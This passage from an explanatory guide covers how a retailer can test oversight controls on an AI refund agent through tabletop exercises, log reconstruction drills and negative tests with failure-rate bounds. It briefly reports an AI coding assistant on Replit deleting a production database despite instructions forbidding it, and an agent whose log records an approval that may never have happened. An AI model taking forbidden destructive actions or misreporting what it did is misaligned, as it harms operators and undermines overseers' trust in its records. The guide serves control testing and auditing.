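An hour is short enough that a small company might run the exercise, and the no-blame rule makes it easier for an employee to admit that she doesn't know whom to call. But the guide tells facilitators to steer the group away from how the AI works and back to accountability and decisions, which is a drawback when judging safety controls. A facilitator who followed that advice would never reach the question about queued refunds. At least one engineer should attend and be allowed to raise technical points. The guide explains how to run the exercise but reports no results from organisations that have used it.

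Much larger exercises have dealt with coordination between organisations. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. The agencies included the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense, and the companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir. Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada sent observers (CyberScoop, 2024). The exercise is now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to work out how agencies and companies would respond together.

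The most informative findings come from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes sessions that the research institute RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were carrying out the attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In a second round, a competing model appeared with equal abilities and few safety constraints. Its developer had released it for anyone to download, so the government lacked the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

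The officials had not agreed on the threshold at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They could not evaluate the model independently, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

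The scenario's design created some of these difficulties. For instance, its designers made the government a backer of the developer, which partly explains the officials' reluctance to act against the company. The missing threshold seems a more reliable finding, since the officials could have named one if their governments had one. A retailer can easily have the same gap. If no one has written down how many wrong refunds count as an emergency, the on-call employee must decide alone while the refunds are still going out.

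### Do tabletop exercises improve later performance?

Most of the evidence comes from disaster exercises in health care, and it is weak. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, searched about 2,400 records for studies of exercises on handling emergencies with many casualties before patients reach hospital, and found 13 that qualified. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise, ten measured what they learned, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two looked at behaviour afterwards, and three at results for the organisation.

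Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand. It included a knowledge test one week later but did not measure what the students did in real emergencies.

Studies outside the review also measured how participants felt. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses*, evaluated a programme for 90 Chinese nurses partly by their satisfaction and self-confidence. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, participants felt readier to handle an outbreak, but the researchers did not check whether anyone's practice had changed. Prashanth and colleagues excluded cybersecurity exercises that had no medical component, so better studies may exist in that field.

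In March 2017, health staff in Manchester took part in two exercises a week apart. The first, Exercise Elsa, was a tabletop discussion with 108 participants. In the second, Exercise Socrates, staff practised in real time how to distribute and treat 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 more needed treatment. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed the staff who had responded to the attack.

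Of the 13 respondents who had attended the tabletop discussion, 5 (38%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 (86%) of the 28 who had attended the real-time exercise. Eight people had attended both. Staff who had taken part in an exercise also felt better prepared by their training than those who had not. But the two groups rated their own performance on the night almost equally, averaging 4.06 and 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

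Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call their study "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The survey had 86 respondents, who chose to take part and judged themselves. The comparison between the two exercises is also weak, because Elsa was mostly for commanders, while most respondents had worked in operational roles on the night, and the hands-on exercise was closer practice for those roles. Parts of the interviews are more persuasive. One participant had learned from an exercise to leave operating theatre space for head injuries, and said this changed decisions on the night.

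These studies all measure whether people perform better after an exercise, but an assessor wants to know how many of a control's faults the discussion will find. Planting faults, such as a dead phone number on the contact list, can give some idea here too. If participants mention only one of five planted faults, a session that raises few problems is weak evidence that the control is sound.

### What people say they would do

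The on-call employee describes her response at eleven in the morning, rested and surrounded by colleagues, but at two in the morning she may panic, misread the alert or decide to wait. One of the Manchester responders recalled panicking for the first couple of minutes, until an action card with written instructions turned up. Such a brief panic would be hard to discover in a discussion. Skryabina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practice under pressure exposed errors that discussions had missed.

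This objection is right about promises, because "I would stop it at once" is a weak prediction. It has much less force against the gaps. If the instructions forbid the employee to halt payments, or the deputy's number doesn't work, that is true however calm or brave she turns out to be. The assessor should confirm such gaps by reading the rule and dialling the number, which takes only minutes, because participants sometimes misremember a rule or overlook a newer version of it.

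A confirmed gap doesn't prove that the real response would fail, because people improvise. The employee might press the button despite the rule, or persuade the payment provider to block the account. But a retailer that relies on her to break its rules has no evidence that the control is ready, and it can fix the rule in an afternoon.

A walkthrough gives much better evidence against a control than for it. If the group finds no gaps, the assessor learns only that the plan makes sense to the participants and that they think it would work. The result also depends on who takes part, because a manager answering for an absent night-shift employee can describe only how the night shift is supposed to work.

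The rest can be tested only by having staff carry out the procedure. Grance and colleagues advise holding a tabletop exercise before a functional one, so that staff find problems such as dead phone numbers before the more expensive session. Once the retailer has changed the rule and corrected the contact list, it could phone the on-call employee on a night she does not know in advance, have her stop a copy of the agent in the staging environment, and time her. If she does it in six minutes, the retailer has one measured time for her and none for the other four people on the rota.

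## Can an outsider reconstruct a decision from the records?

Every drill in the staging environment and every refund the agent handles during a trial run leaves records. If something goes wrong after launch, an investigator may have only similar records to work from. To test the records before launch, someone who had no part in a case tries to reconstruct what happened from the records alone, within a time limit.

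### Running the exercise

The assessor picks one finished case from the trial run. The team that built the agent should not choose it, because the team may pick a case whose records it knows to be good. The most useful case is one in which a control had to act, which for the refund agent would be a refund above $200.

The assessor then gives the records to an outsider, perhaps an accountant from another department, and asks five questions:

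- What did the system receive?
- What did it do?
- Which version of the system was running, and under which instructions?
- Who approved the action?
- What changed afterwards?

The outsider may request more records but may not ask anyone what happened. The engineer probably remembers a refund from last Tuesday, but a year later she won't, and she may have left the company. The outsider cites the record that supports each answer, and may answer that the records are insufficient.

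Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a similar exercise in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. In his "proof drill", a team from several departments has a fixed time to assemble the file on one recent case, and an independent reviewer must be able to follow the file from start to finish. The team may include people who know the system, so giving the records directly to an outsider is a somewhat harder test.

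He illustrates the need for the drill with an imagined firm that uses an AI tool to rank customer complaints, some of them about safety. An investigator asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for what, but it has no record that connects the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final ranking.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work but warns against treating it as a universal benchmark, because the right window depends on the risk. Three days seems ample for one disputed refund, but it is a long time if the retailer has switched the agent off after a malfunction and can't safely restart it until someone knows what happened.

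If the team misses the deadline, he would treat this as a sign of a gap in the controls, to be fixed and retested, not as proof of wrongdoing. His essay is a proposal and reports no results from actual drills.

### The four parts of a case file

Bouzoukas asks for four things in the file. The right-hand column applies them to a $450 refund:

| Part | General contents | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
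| Audit trail | The input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times | The customer's email, the agent's decision, the approval and the payment |
| "System in force" record | The model or build, its instructions, the key settings and the approval of any important change | The model version, the agent's instructions that day, the $200 limit and who last changed it |
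| Chain of reliance | The inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from | The order record with the price paid, and the warehouse's entry for the returned item |
| Accountability and learning record | The owner, the checks made, monitoring data for the period and the reasons for later changes | The head of customer service as owner, that day's refund total and any later change to the rules |

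The system-in-force record is probably the easiest to neglect. Instructions and settings are usually stored outside the log, and they change. An assessor reviewing documents before launch is right to read the current values from the live system, but an investigator can't reliably tell from October's values which ones applied to a refund paid in June.

Because a file like this could grow indefinitely, Bouzoukas limits the drill to cases where a model's output changes a step with consequences, such as which complaint is handled first. The team may also redact or summarise confidential material, as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. For the refund, the team could remove the customer's home address but would have to keep the order number.

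### One refund from the trial run

Since the artifact review, the retailer has improved its log. Approval entries used to contain only the word "approved", and they now give a name and a time. The accountant receives the records of a $450 refund for an espresso machine and has two hours. (The case is invented.)

She answers the first two questions in fifteen minutes. A customer wrote that the machine leaked. The agent looked up the order, asked for approval at 2:03:10 p.m. and sent the payment at 2:03:41.

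The log gives the model version but not the agent's instructions. The code repository contains three sets of instructions from that week, and no record shows which set the agent was using. Two require the customer to return a faulty appliance before the agent pays, while the third lets the agent pay at once. The accountant therefore can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions.

The approval entry now reads "approved by D. Marsh, 2:03 p.m.", as requested in the artifact review, but the accountant finds that it was written from the agent's own account. The approval service deletes each request once it is closed, so the only evidence that Marsh approved the refund is the agent's report that he did.

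Marsh may well have approved it in 31 seconds. But an assessor who has heard about the payment system's thirty-second rule will see that the system may have stopped waiting and paid, and that the agent may have taken the completed payment as a sign of approval. The records fit both explanations. During a trial, the retailer can still find out which is right by having approvers keep a separate list and repeating the case, but after launch it might never find out.

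For the last question, about later changes, the file contains nothing. Either nobody changed anything after the refund or nobody wrote it down.

### Altered, missing and self-written records

The accountant's difficulties show why it helps to judge records separately on integrity, completeness and independence. Here, records have integrity if nobody has altered them since they were written, completeness if nothing relevant is missing, and independence if someone or something other than the agent wrote them. The approval entry, for example, may be false even if nobody has altered it.

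**Integrity** is the quality that technology handles best. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls for a digital signature on every record and a hash chain or similar structure to link the records. A hash is a short code computed from data, and each record in a hash chain contains the hash of the previous record. If someone edits or removes an old record, the hashes no longer match. A person who controls both the storage and the signing key could rebuild the chain, so an outside party should hold a recent hash for comparison.

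Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* that hashes help detect alteration within a collection of records, but that the authenticity of the source needs a separate check. If the agent writes a false approval and the system hashes it a millisecond later, the hash only helps show that the false approval hasn't been changed since.

**Completeness** is harder to establish, because a hash chain reveals that a record was deleted but not that one was never written. The five-plane design gives each record identifiers for related records, so an investigator who finds the payment can see that there should also be an approval. It also requires a system to represent "this record is missing" differently from "no action occurred". The retailer's file doesn't make this distinction for later changes. A dated entry stating that the owner had reviewed the case and changed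 nothing would have been enough.

Incomplete records can still be useful if an investigator knows what they rule out. The paper's software uses the surviving records to work out the widest set of actions that could have occurred. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, that set never omitted an action that had taken place, and adding records never enlarged it. An investigator with half the records could then say what the agent certainly did not do. However, the workflows were artificial, and the person reporting the test is the design's sole author, who is affiliated with a company.

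**Independence** depends on which system writes the record. In the five-plane design, the layer that checks the agent's actions writes it, rather than the agent itself. The retailer could have the approval service write an entry whenever an employee clicks "approve", using an account the agent can't access. The payment provider's monthly statement is another independent source that already exists.

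This matters more for AI agents than for most software. A conventional program writes "approved" because a particular line of code ran. An agent may compose its account of events the way it composes an email to a customer, and the account can be wrong without any intention to deceive. Yun and colleagues advise keeping such accounts identifiable as generated, so that nobody mistakes them for observations.

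### Correct answers without evidence

An outsider can also get the right answer for a bad reason. The accountant might assume that the newest instructions were in force on the day of the refund, and happen to be right. An assessor who checked only whether her answer was correct would then conclude that the records were fine.

Yun and colleagues measured this problem in 64 cases from simulated runs of AI agents doing banking tasks. The agents had been told to list the inputs behind each action, using short labels such as "in-3". In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited in-3. The label presumably refers to the bill, but confirming that requires a table that links labels to records. The researchers gave investigators this table in some conditions but not others.

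The investigators were two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They had to say which earlier records contained the account number (or whatever other value the agent had used) and which of those records the agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the question about citations without the table, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. The results for those 28 cases were:

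| | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: made an unsupported claim | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims that were nevertheless true | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |
| With the table: made an unsupported claim | 4 | 5 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it was not reading carelessly. It then guessed beyond what the evidence supported, and its guesses were usually right.

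A second reader would not have solved the problem. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same true but unsupported answer, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table. A retailer is better off using the simple program for questions this mechanical.

The study was limited to one simulated bank, 13 different tasks and a single response from each model in each condition. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't measure how often real logs lack one. They also didn't test human investigators, who may be more cautious or may guess just as freely.

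Even so, the exercise should borrow the scoring method. The assessor marks each answer separately for whether it is true and whether the cited record supports it, and counts a true answer without support as a gap in the records. The assessor can also test for guessing by removing one record from the file beforehand. If the accountant fills that gap with a sensible guess, she may have guessed elsewhere too.

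### What agent software tends to record

The retailer will probably build its agent with an existing toolkit and may assume that the toolkit's standard log is good enough. Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, examined this assumption in three 2026 papers. He designed the measures, wrote the software and did the scoring himself, so someone else needs to confirm the numbers.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared six common ways of building agents or recording their actions, among them Amazon's Bedrock Agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. For each, he ran his software on one example log and classified seven kinds of information. The table counts the examples in which an investigator could recover each kind:

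| Information | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| What it received | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Who was operating it | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What it had permission to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What state the action left behind | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Which policy applied | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| How the model reasoned | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The retailer's log is similar. It records the agent's actions well but has little useful information about the rules that applied. One step in the Bedrock example lists "refund-policy-v3" as the active policy. A similar entry in the retailer's log would have saved the accountant most of her second hour.

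Solozobov scores each example by counting full recovery as 1, partial recovery as 0.5 and anything else as 0, then dividing the total by seven. The two best examples score 6/7, or 85.7%, and the two worst score 3/7, or 42.9%. One of the worst has no information about the policy, the permissions or the result, while the other has the permissions in full and the result in part but does not identify the operator.

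These figures are a poor guide to choosing a toolkit. Each comes from one hand-made example, included with Solozobov's software to show that the software can read the format. A developer could change the result by adding a policy entry to the log, and Solozobov acknowledges that real logs may be richer or poorer than the examples. The table is more useful as a list of entries a team should check for in its own logs.

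*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that because a log exists, it contains the evidence needed to answer the question at hand. For example, a tool firewall records whether it allowed an agent's request, but that record does not establish what the request then did to the target system. Similarly, the retailer's log could show that the payment system accepted a refund without showing whether the money reached the customer.

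The paper tests his method on 140 synthetic scenarios, 20 of each kind. Completeness was 100% for conventional rule-based software. For agents, it depended on the arrangement and on whether the work stayed inside one platform:

| Arrangement | Inside one platform | Across platforms |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the agent's actions | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| One agent with tools | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |

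This test can't confirm the plausible idea that records get worse as more agents and platforms become involved, because Solozobov built that expectation into both the scenarios and the scoring software. He describes the results as the behaviour of his implementation, with no external validation.

The scores also depend heavily on how hidden reasoning is counted. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. From public reports, Solozobov could recover two of the seven kinds of information in full and two in part. Two more were missing, and the seventh, the model's reasoning, was hidden. The toolkit comparison gives hidden reasoning no credit, so the incident scores 3/7, or 42.9%. The maturity model gives it full credit, which raises the score to 4/7, or 57.1%, because it holds that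 an investigator should ask whether the agent stayed within its permissions, not how it reasoned. The higher score seems too generous, since the permissions were one of the two missing items.

The maturity model's rule for combining results is better than its percentages. The model has five levels, from assembling evidence by hand after a challenge to continuously monitoring its quality. An organisation gets a level for each kind of information, and its overall level is the lowest of those needed to answer the investigator's questions. A retailer with excellent payment records but no record of its agent's instructions would get a low overall level if the investigator asked about the instructions.

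The remaining paper, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026), applies similar checks to safety tests. A reader of a test report may learn that an agent passed but be unable to establish which model was tested or what judged the result. Solozobov scored four test or activity logs on twelve items, again giving each item 1, 0.5 or 0. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, and his software rated none of the logs sufficient for a named decision. None met the conditions for rerunning the case with a change, such as a different permission.

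Two real public logs, one from a coding agent and one from a web-research agent, both scored 0.458 but were missing different information. The coding log did not identify anything that had judged the agent's work. The web-research log identified the judge, but its record of the agent's messages and tool calls was incomplete.

He also made two synthetic logs of the same billing exchange, both marked as successful. The plain version scored 0.542 and failed his release check. The other scored 0.667 and passed because it also included the exact model version, the identity of the scorer and monitor, and the scores given. The pair shows that logs marked with the same result can contain different amounts of evidence for it, though he constructed them to show this.

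The scale is lenient in places. Two of the twelve items do not come from the log. The user supplies the purpose of the test, and the software adds its own statement of what the result can't support. The coding log received full marks on three items, but only one of those scores was justified. The sample is also small, with four inputs. Only one was a real log from an established testing tool, Inspect, and it came from a run with a mock model.

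### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Bouzoukas describes such recording as a precondition for tracing what a system did and for monitoring it once it is on the market.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, nine days earlier (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

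If a high-risk system is on the market before these rules take effect for it, they will generally cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The stand-alone category covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It could well include an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that handles refunds for espresso machines.

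Solozobov notes that the Act sets no numeric threshold for how complete the records must be. European standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply. Until those standards are published, a company has little to measure its logs against. It could at least try reconstructing a few cases to see whether an investigator could use the logs.

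### After a successful reconstruction

If the retailer adds the instructions to its log and has the approval service write its own entries, the accountant may be able to answer all five questions about the next case within an hour. If that happens, the retailer has good evidence that an outsider can explain one case from its records.

The decision in that case may still have been wrong. The file might clearly show that the agent paid $450 for a machine the customer had bought for $45, and that Marsh approved the payment after looking at the correct price. The approval step would then have failed even though the records were excellent.

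Other cases may also have worse records. If one refund in ten is badly recorded, a case picked at random will still pass nine times out of ten. The bad records are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Solozobov cites work on auditing agents finding that errors, retries, approvals and handovers between agents are often missing from logs or poorly covered, and those are the cases an investigator is most likely to need. After checking one ordinary refund, the assessor should therefore choose more difficult cases: a refund that an employee refused, one where the payment failed and went through on the second attempt, and one from an afternoon when the approval service was slow.

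## How does a team plan tests that a bad control would fail?

The retailer suspects that its payment system pays large refunds whenever the approval service is slow. An engineer has mentioned such a rule, and the records of the espresso machine refund are consistent with it. Instead of waiting for a busy afternoon to find out, the retailer could deliberately slow the approval service in the staging environment and check whether the system pays a large refund.

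Slowing the service down would be a negative test, one in which the control must refuse, block, alert or stop. It belongs in the plan the team writes before testing begins.

The plan states what failure would look like, but the team can learn how the control behaves only by running the tests. As in a walkthrough, setting the standard first keeps the team from adjusting it to fit the result.

### Writing one entry

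A good entry has eight fields. For the slow approval service, they might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim at risk | No refund above $200 goes out without a person's approval, even when the approval service is slow |
| Starting state | Staging environment, current version of the agent, limit of $200 |
| Triggering event | The agent requests a $450 refund and the approval service gives no answer for ten minutes |
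| Required response | The payment system holds the refund and alerts a supervisor within five minutes |
| Independent evidence | The test bank account's statement and the approval service's own records |
| Pass rule | No payment without approval in any trial, and an alert in every trial |
| Safe limits | Test money, invented customers, at most 300 refunds |
| Who stops the test | The platform engineer, by disconnecting the test bank account |

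To specify the required response, the team often has to settle a question that nobody has decided. A request that times out could count as refused, approved or still waiting. The retailer's system treats it as approved, perhaps because a programmer wanted to spare customers a delay. Waiting is safer when the money may never be recovered, and the head of customer service should make that decision.

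The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the agent, whose log has already recorded an approval that may never have happened. The engineer also needs a way to end the test that doesn't depend on the control under test. Using the stop button to end a test of the stop button could go badly. (Staging matters for the same reason, since a failed test on the live system would pay out real money.)

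The plan also needs a rule for missing evidence. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a testing system for computer-using agents, provides a good one. Each check can result in a pass, a violation or a "monitor error", which means that the check could not run. A monitor error blocks the test from use just as a violation does. By that rule, a trial in which the bank statement never arrived does not count as a pass.

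In the retailer's first trial, the $450 leaves the test account after thirty seconds, and the supervisor hears nothing. That one failure shows that the approval step isn't ready, and it won't be until someone repairs it, however many later trials succeed.

### Timeouts, outages and absent staff

Teams tend to think first of forbidden requests, such as an agent trying to use a tool it shouldn't have. Most of the other entries in the retailer's plan involve no misbehaviour at all:

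| Problem | Triggering event | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing approval | A request to pay $450 arrives with no approval attached | The payment system refuses it |
| Lost connection | The connection drops just after the agent sends a $150 refund, so no confirmation arrives | The customer receives $150 once, even if the agent tries again |
| Failed monitor | The program that adds up hourly refunds stops running | A supervisor learns within ten minutes that nobody is watching the total |
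| Unavailable staff | The on-call employee does not answer | Someone else halts the agent within fifteen minutes of the first warning |
| Failed records | The log storage is full | The agent issues no refunds until the system can record them again |
| Forbidden request | The agent tries to use a tool that is not on its list | The system refuses and records the attempt |

The failed monitor is probably the easiest to overlook, because a broken alarm and a quiet night look the same.

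Developers seem to write few tests of this kind. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites research on open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those covered security. Testing a timeout requires fault injection (deliberately causing the fault), which agent toolkits rarely support. The retailer's engineers may have to write a small program that sits in front of the approval service and withholds the service's answers.

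The same paper describes how hard it is to decide whether an agent's output is correct when one email can have several acceptable replies. Tests of controls avoid much of this difficulty if the required response concerns money or access instead of wording, because a tester can check, for example, whether the test account paid $450.

### Starting from the agent's mistake

A team can waste most of its trials by waiting for the agent to go wrong. Suppose the agent requests a wrong refund above $200 once in every 1,000 emails, and the approval step lets one in twenty of those through. The chance that an email leads to a wrong payment is then:

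1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

To test the approval step, a team could send wrong requests directly to the payment system, as if the agent had already made its mistake, and expect about one in twenty to get through. If the team fed the agent ordinary emails instead, it would need tens of thousands of them to see the approval step fail even a few times.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) separates the probability that a failure occurs from the probability that it causes harm despite the controls. The expected loss from one kind of failure is the product of these two probabilities and the average size of the harm. Each factor needs its own evidence, and the evidence for the second probability comes from tests that begin with the failure. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. One example claim is that a check on the server rejects refunds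 over the limit whatever the model writes. R-BED is an independent researcher's preprint and has not been empirically validated, but this part of the argument relies only on arithmetic.

Direct requests test how the payment system reacts to a mistake, but not whether the agent has another way to pay, such as the tool that issues store credit. The retailer therefore also needs some trials that run from the customer's email to the bank.

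A system that passes a security scan still needs these tests. SC Media, a trade publication, gives the example of an agent that searches a company's internal documents. The agent passed a scan for known attacks but gave classified files to people who weren't authorized to see them, because no test had checked whether the search enforced access rights. SC Media recommends testing each policy rule by creating the situation it was written for.

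It also warns that a series of permitted steps can together break a rule. The retailer's plan should therefore include the customer with nine refunds of $190 each, because the approval step would not stop them.

### Can the test tell a good control from a bad one?

A test is informative if a bad control would probably fail it and a good control would probably pass. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how informative a test is by dividing the probability that a bad control passes by the probability that a good control passes. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the calculation also works for controls.

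Suppose a bad control fails a certain test 90% of the time and a good control fails it 10% of the time. A bad control is then 1/9 as likely to pass as a good one (0.10/0.90). An assessor who thought the control equally likely to be good or bad should lower the chance that it is bad from 50% to 10% after a pass. If good controls failed the same test 85% of the time, the ratio would be 2/3 (0.10/0.15), and the chance would fall only to 40%. These failure rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

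The team can estimate the first rate by trying the test on a control it knows to be bad. In the staging environment, the retailer could remove the approval step and run the test again. If the $450 still doesn't leave the account, the test can't detect a missing approval step, perhaps because the test account has no money. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous ability, but that almost none publish how often their testing methods bring it out.

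A control that blocked every refund would pass every negative test in the plan, so the team also needs to test refunds that the control must allow, such as a $150 refund that needs no approval and a $450 refund that an employee has approved. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that AI developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

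### Planted cases

The program or person that judges the tests can be wrong too. Suppose the retailer writes a script that compares the bank statement with the list of approvals and reports any payment that isn't on the list. Before relying on the script, the assessor adds an unapproved payment to a copy of the statement. If the script doesn't report that payment, its earlier passes can't be trusted.

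Kadu and colleagues used planted cases on a larger scale. EnvOS creates tasks in which something changes while an agent is working. In one task, the agent reads the location of a clinic appointment, the location changes, and the agent then has to book correctly. If the agent fails, the fault may lie with the agent, but the change may also have happened at the wrong moment, or the scoring program may have made a mistake. EnvOS therefore checks each task before any AI model attempts it. For each kind of check, Kadu and colleagues state the fault it targets and what passing does not prove. Three of them are:

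| Check | Fault it targets | What passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the change | The change happens before the agent sees the old value, or happens twice | That the agent noticed the old value |
| A script completes every generated task | The task is impossible | That all future tasks are possible |
| Planted records, some damaged and some valid | The scoring program accepts a damaged record or rejects a valid one | That it would catch unknown kinds of damage |

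The last column is worth adding to any test plan. For the slow approval service, the retailer might write that passing does not show what happens when the service returns an error message instead of failing to respond.

Kadu and colleagues also check that a deliberately poor script fails where it should. For example, a script that relies on being shown the new location must fail when the task hides it.

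The researchers then tested the finished system with several sets of planted records. For one set, they built cases specified by an AI model that had seen only excerpts from the rules and the format of the records. EnvOS accepted all 10 valid records. Of the 26 damaged ones, it caught 24 and gave no verdict on the other two.

For another set, a different AI model designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. EnvOS caught 25 of the 39 damaged records in this set but accepted 12 as clean, and it rejected 3 of the 16 valid ones. Simple checks of the logs caught only 4 of the 39. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in this set, but they kept the original counts as their main result. Neither set came from an independent research team.

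The two sets differ in too many ways to tell why the second was harder. But the results suggest that the people who built a checking system should not be the only ones to choose the faults planted to test it. An accountant from another department might think of splitting a payment across two days, which would never have occurred to the script's author.

Tests don't always follow even a careful plan. In their early experiments, Kadu and colleagues planned to check whether each run was valid before scoring it, but their code tested for success first and never checked whether successful runs were valid. They disclosed this and found that correcting the rules didn't change the verdicts.

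### What a run without failures shows

If the retailer repairs its payment system and repeats the slow-approval test 59 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A standard calculation gives how high it could be.

If a control fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

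(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 4.95%. The retailer can say that its tests support a failure rate below 5%. For other numbers of trials:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

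The 95% means that a control with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 5%, which would also depend on what the retailer had reason to believe before testing.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often the control has to act. If fifty refunds a day need approval, a failure rate just under 1% would still let an unapproved refund through about every two days. The retailer should first decide what rate is tolerable, then calculate the number of trials needed. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents work under injected faults, plans its tests this way and estimates that claiming a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs in each setting.

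*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a procedure for AI evaluation, also sets its tolerance beforehand. In one test, its evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, so the upper bound on its rate of wrong admissions was 13.9%. The evaluator passed because this was below the 20% tolerance. It would have failed with the same result if the tolerance had been 10%.

A report that "no failures occurred" is of little use without the number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one measure for which a developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

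The calculation also assumes that the team reports every attempt. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 trials. If the retailer started again after each failure without repairing anything, it would have about a 39% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. After a failure, the team should find the cause, repair it and start a new count, and it should include the failed run in its report.

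### When the trials are not independent

Suppose the retailer writes 30 test emails and has a program reword each of them nine times, for a total of 300 tests. Tests based on the same email will tend to pass or fail together, so the 300 tests can provide much less information than 300 independently written ones.

Kaur divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard correction from survey statistics, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten tests in each group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 tests count as about 158 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they count as 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. For correlations between 0 and 1, Kaur treats the corrected number as only a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the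 grouping directly.

A correlation near 1 is quite likely for a control like the approval step, because the payment system compares an amount with 200 and does not use the wording of the email. The retailer would learn almost nothing new by rewording the email, and much more by changing the payment tool, the currency or the response time of the approval service.

### When the tests do not resemble use

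The upper bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose the retailer had not known about the thirty-second rule and had tested the approval step 299 times in a staging environment where the approval service always answers within five seconds. The step would have passed every time, and the retailer would have reported a failure rate below 1%. If the approval service takes longer than thirty seconds to answer 4% of real requests during a sale, the payment system would pay those requests without approval.

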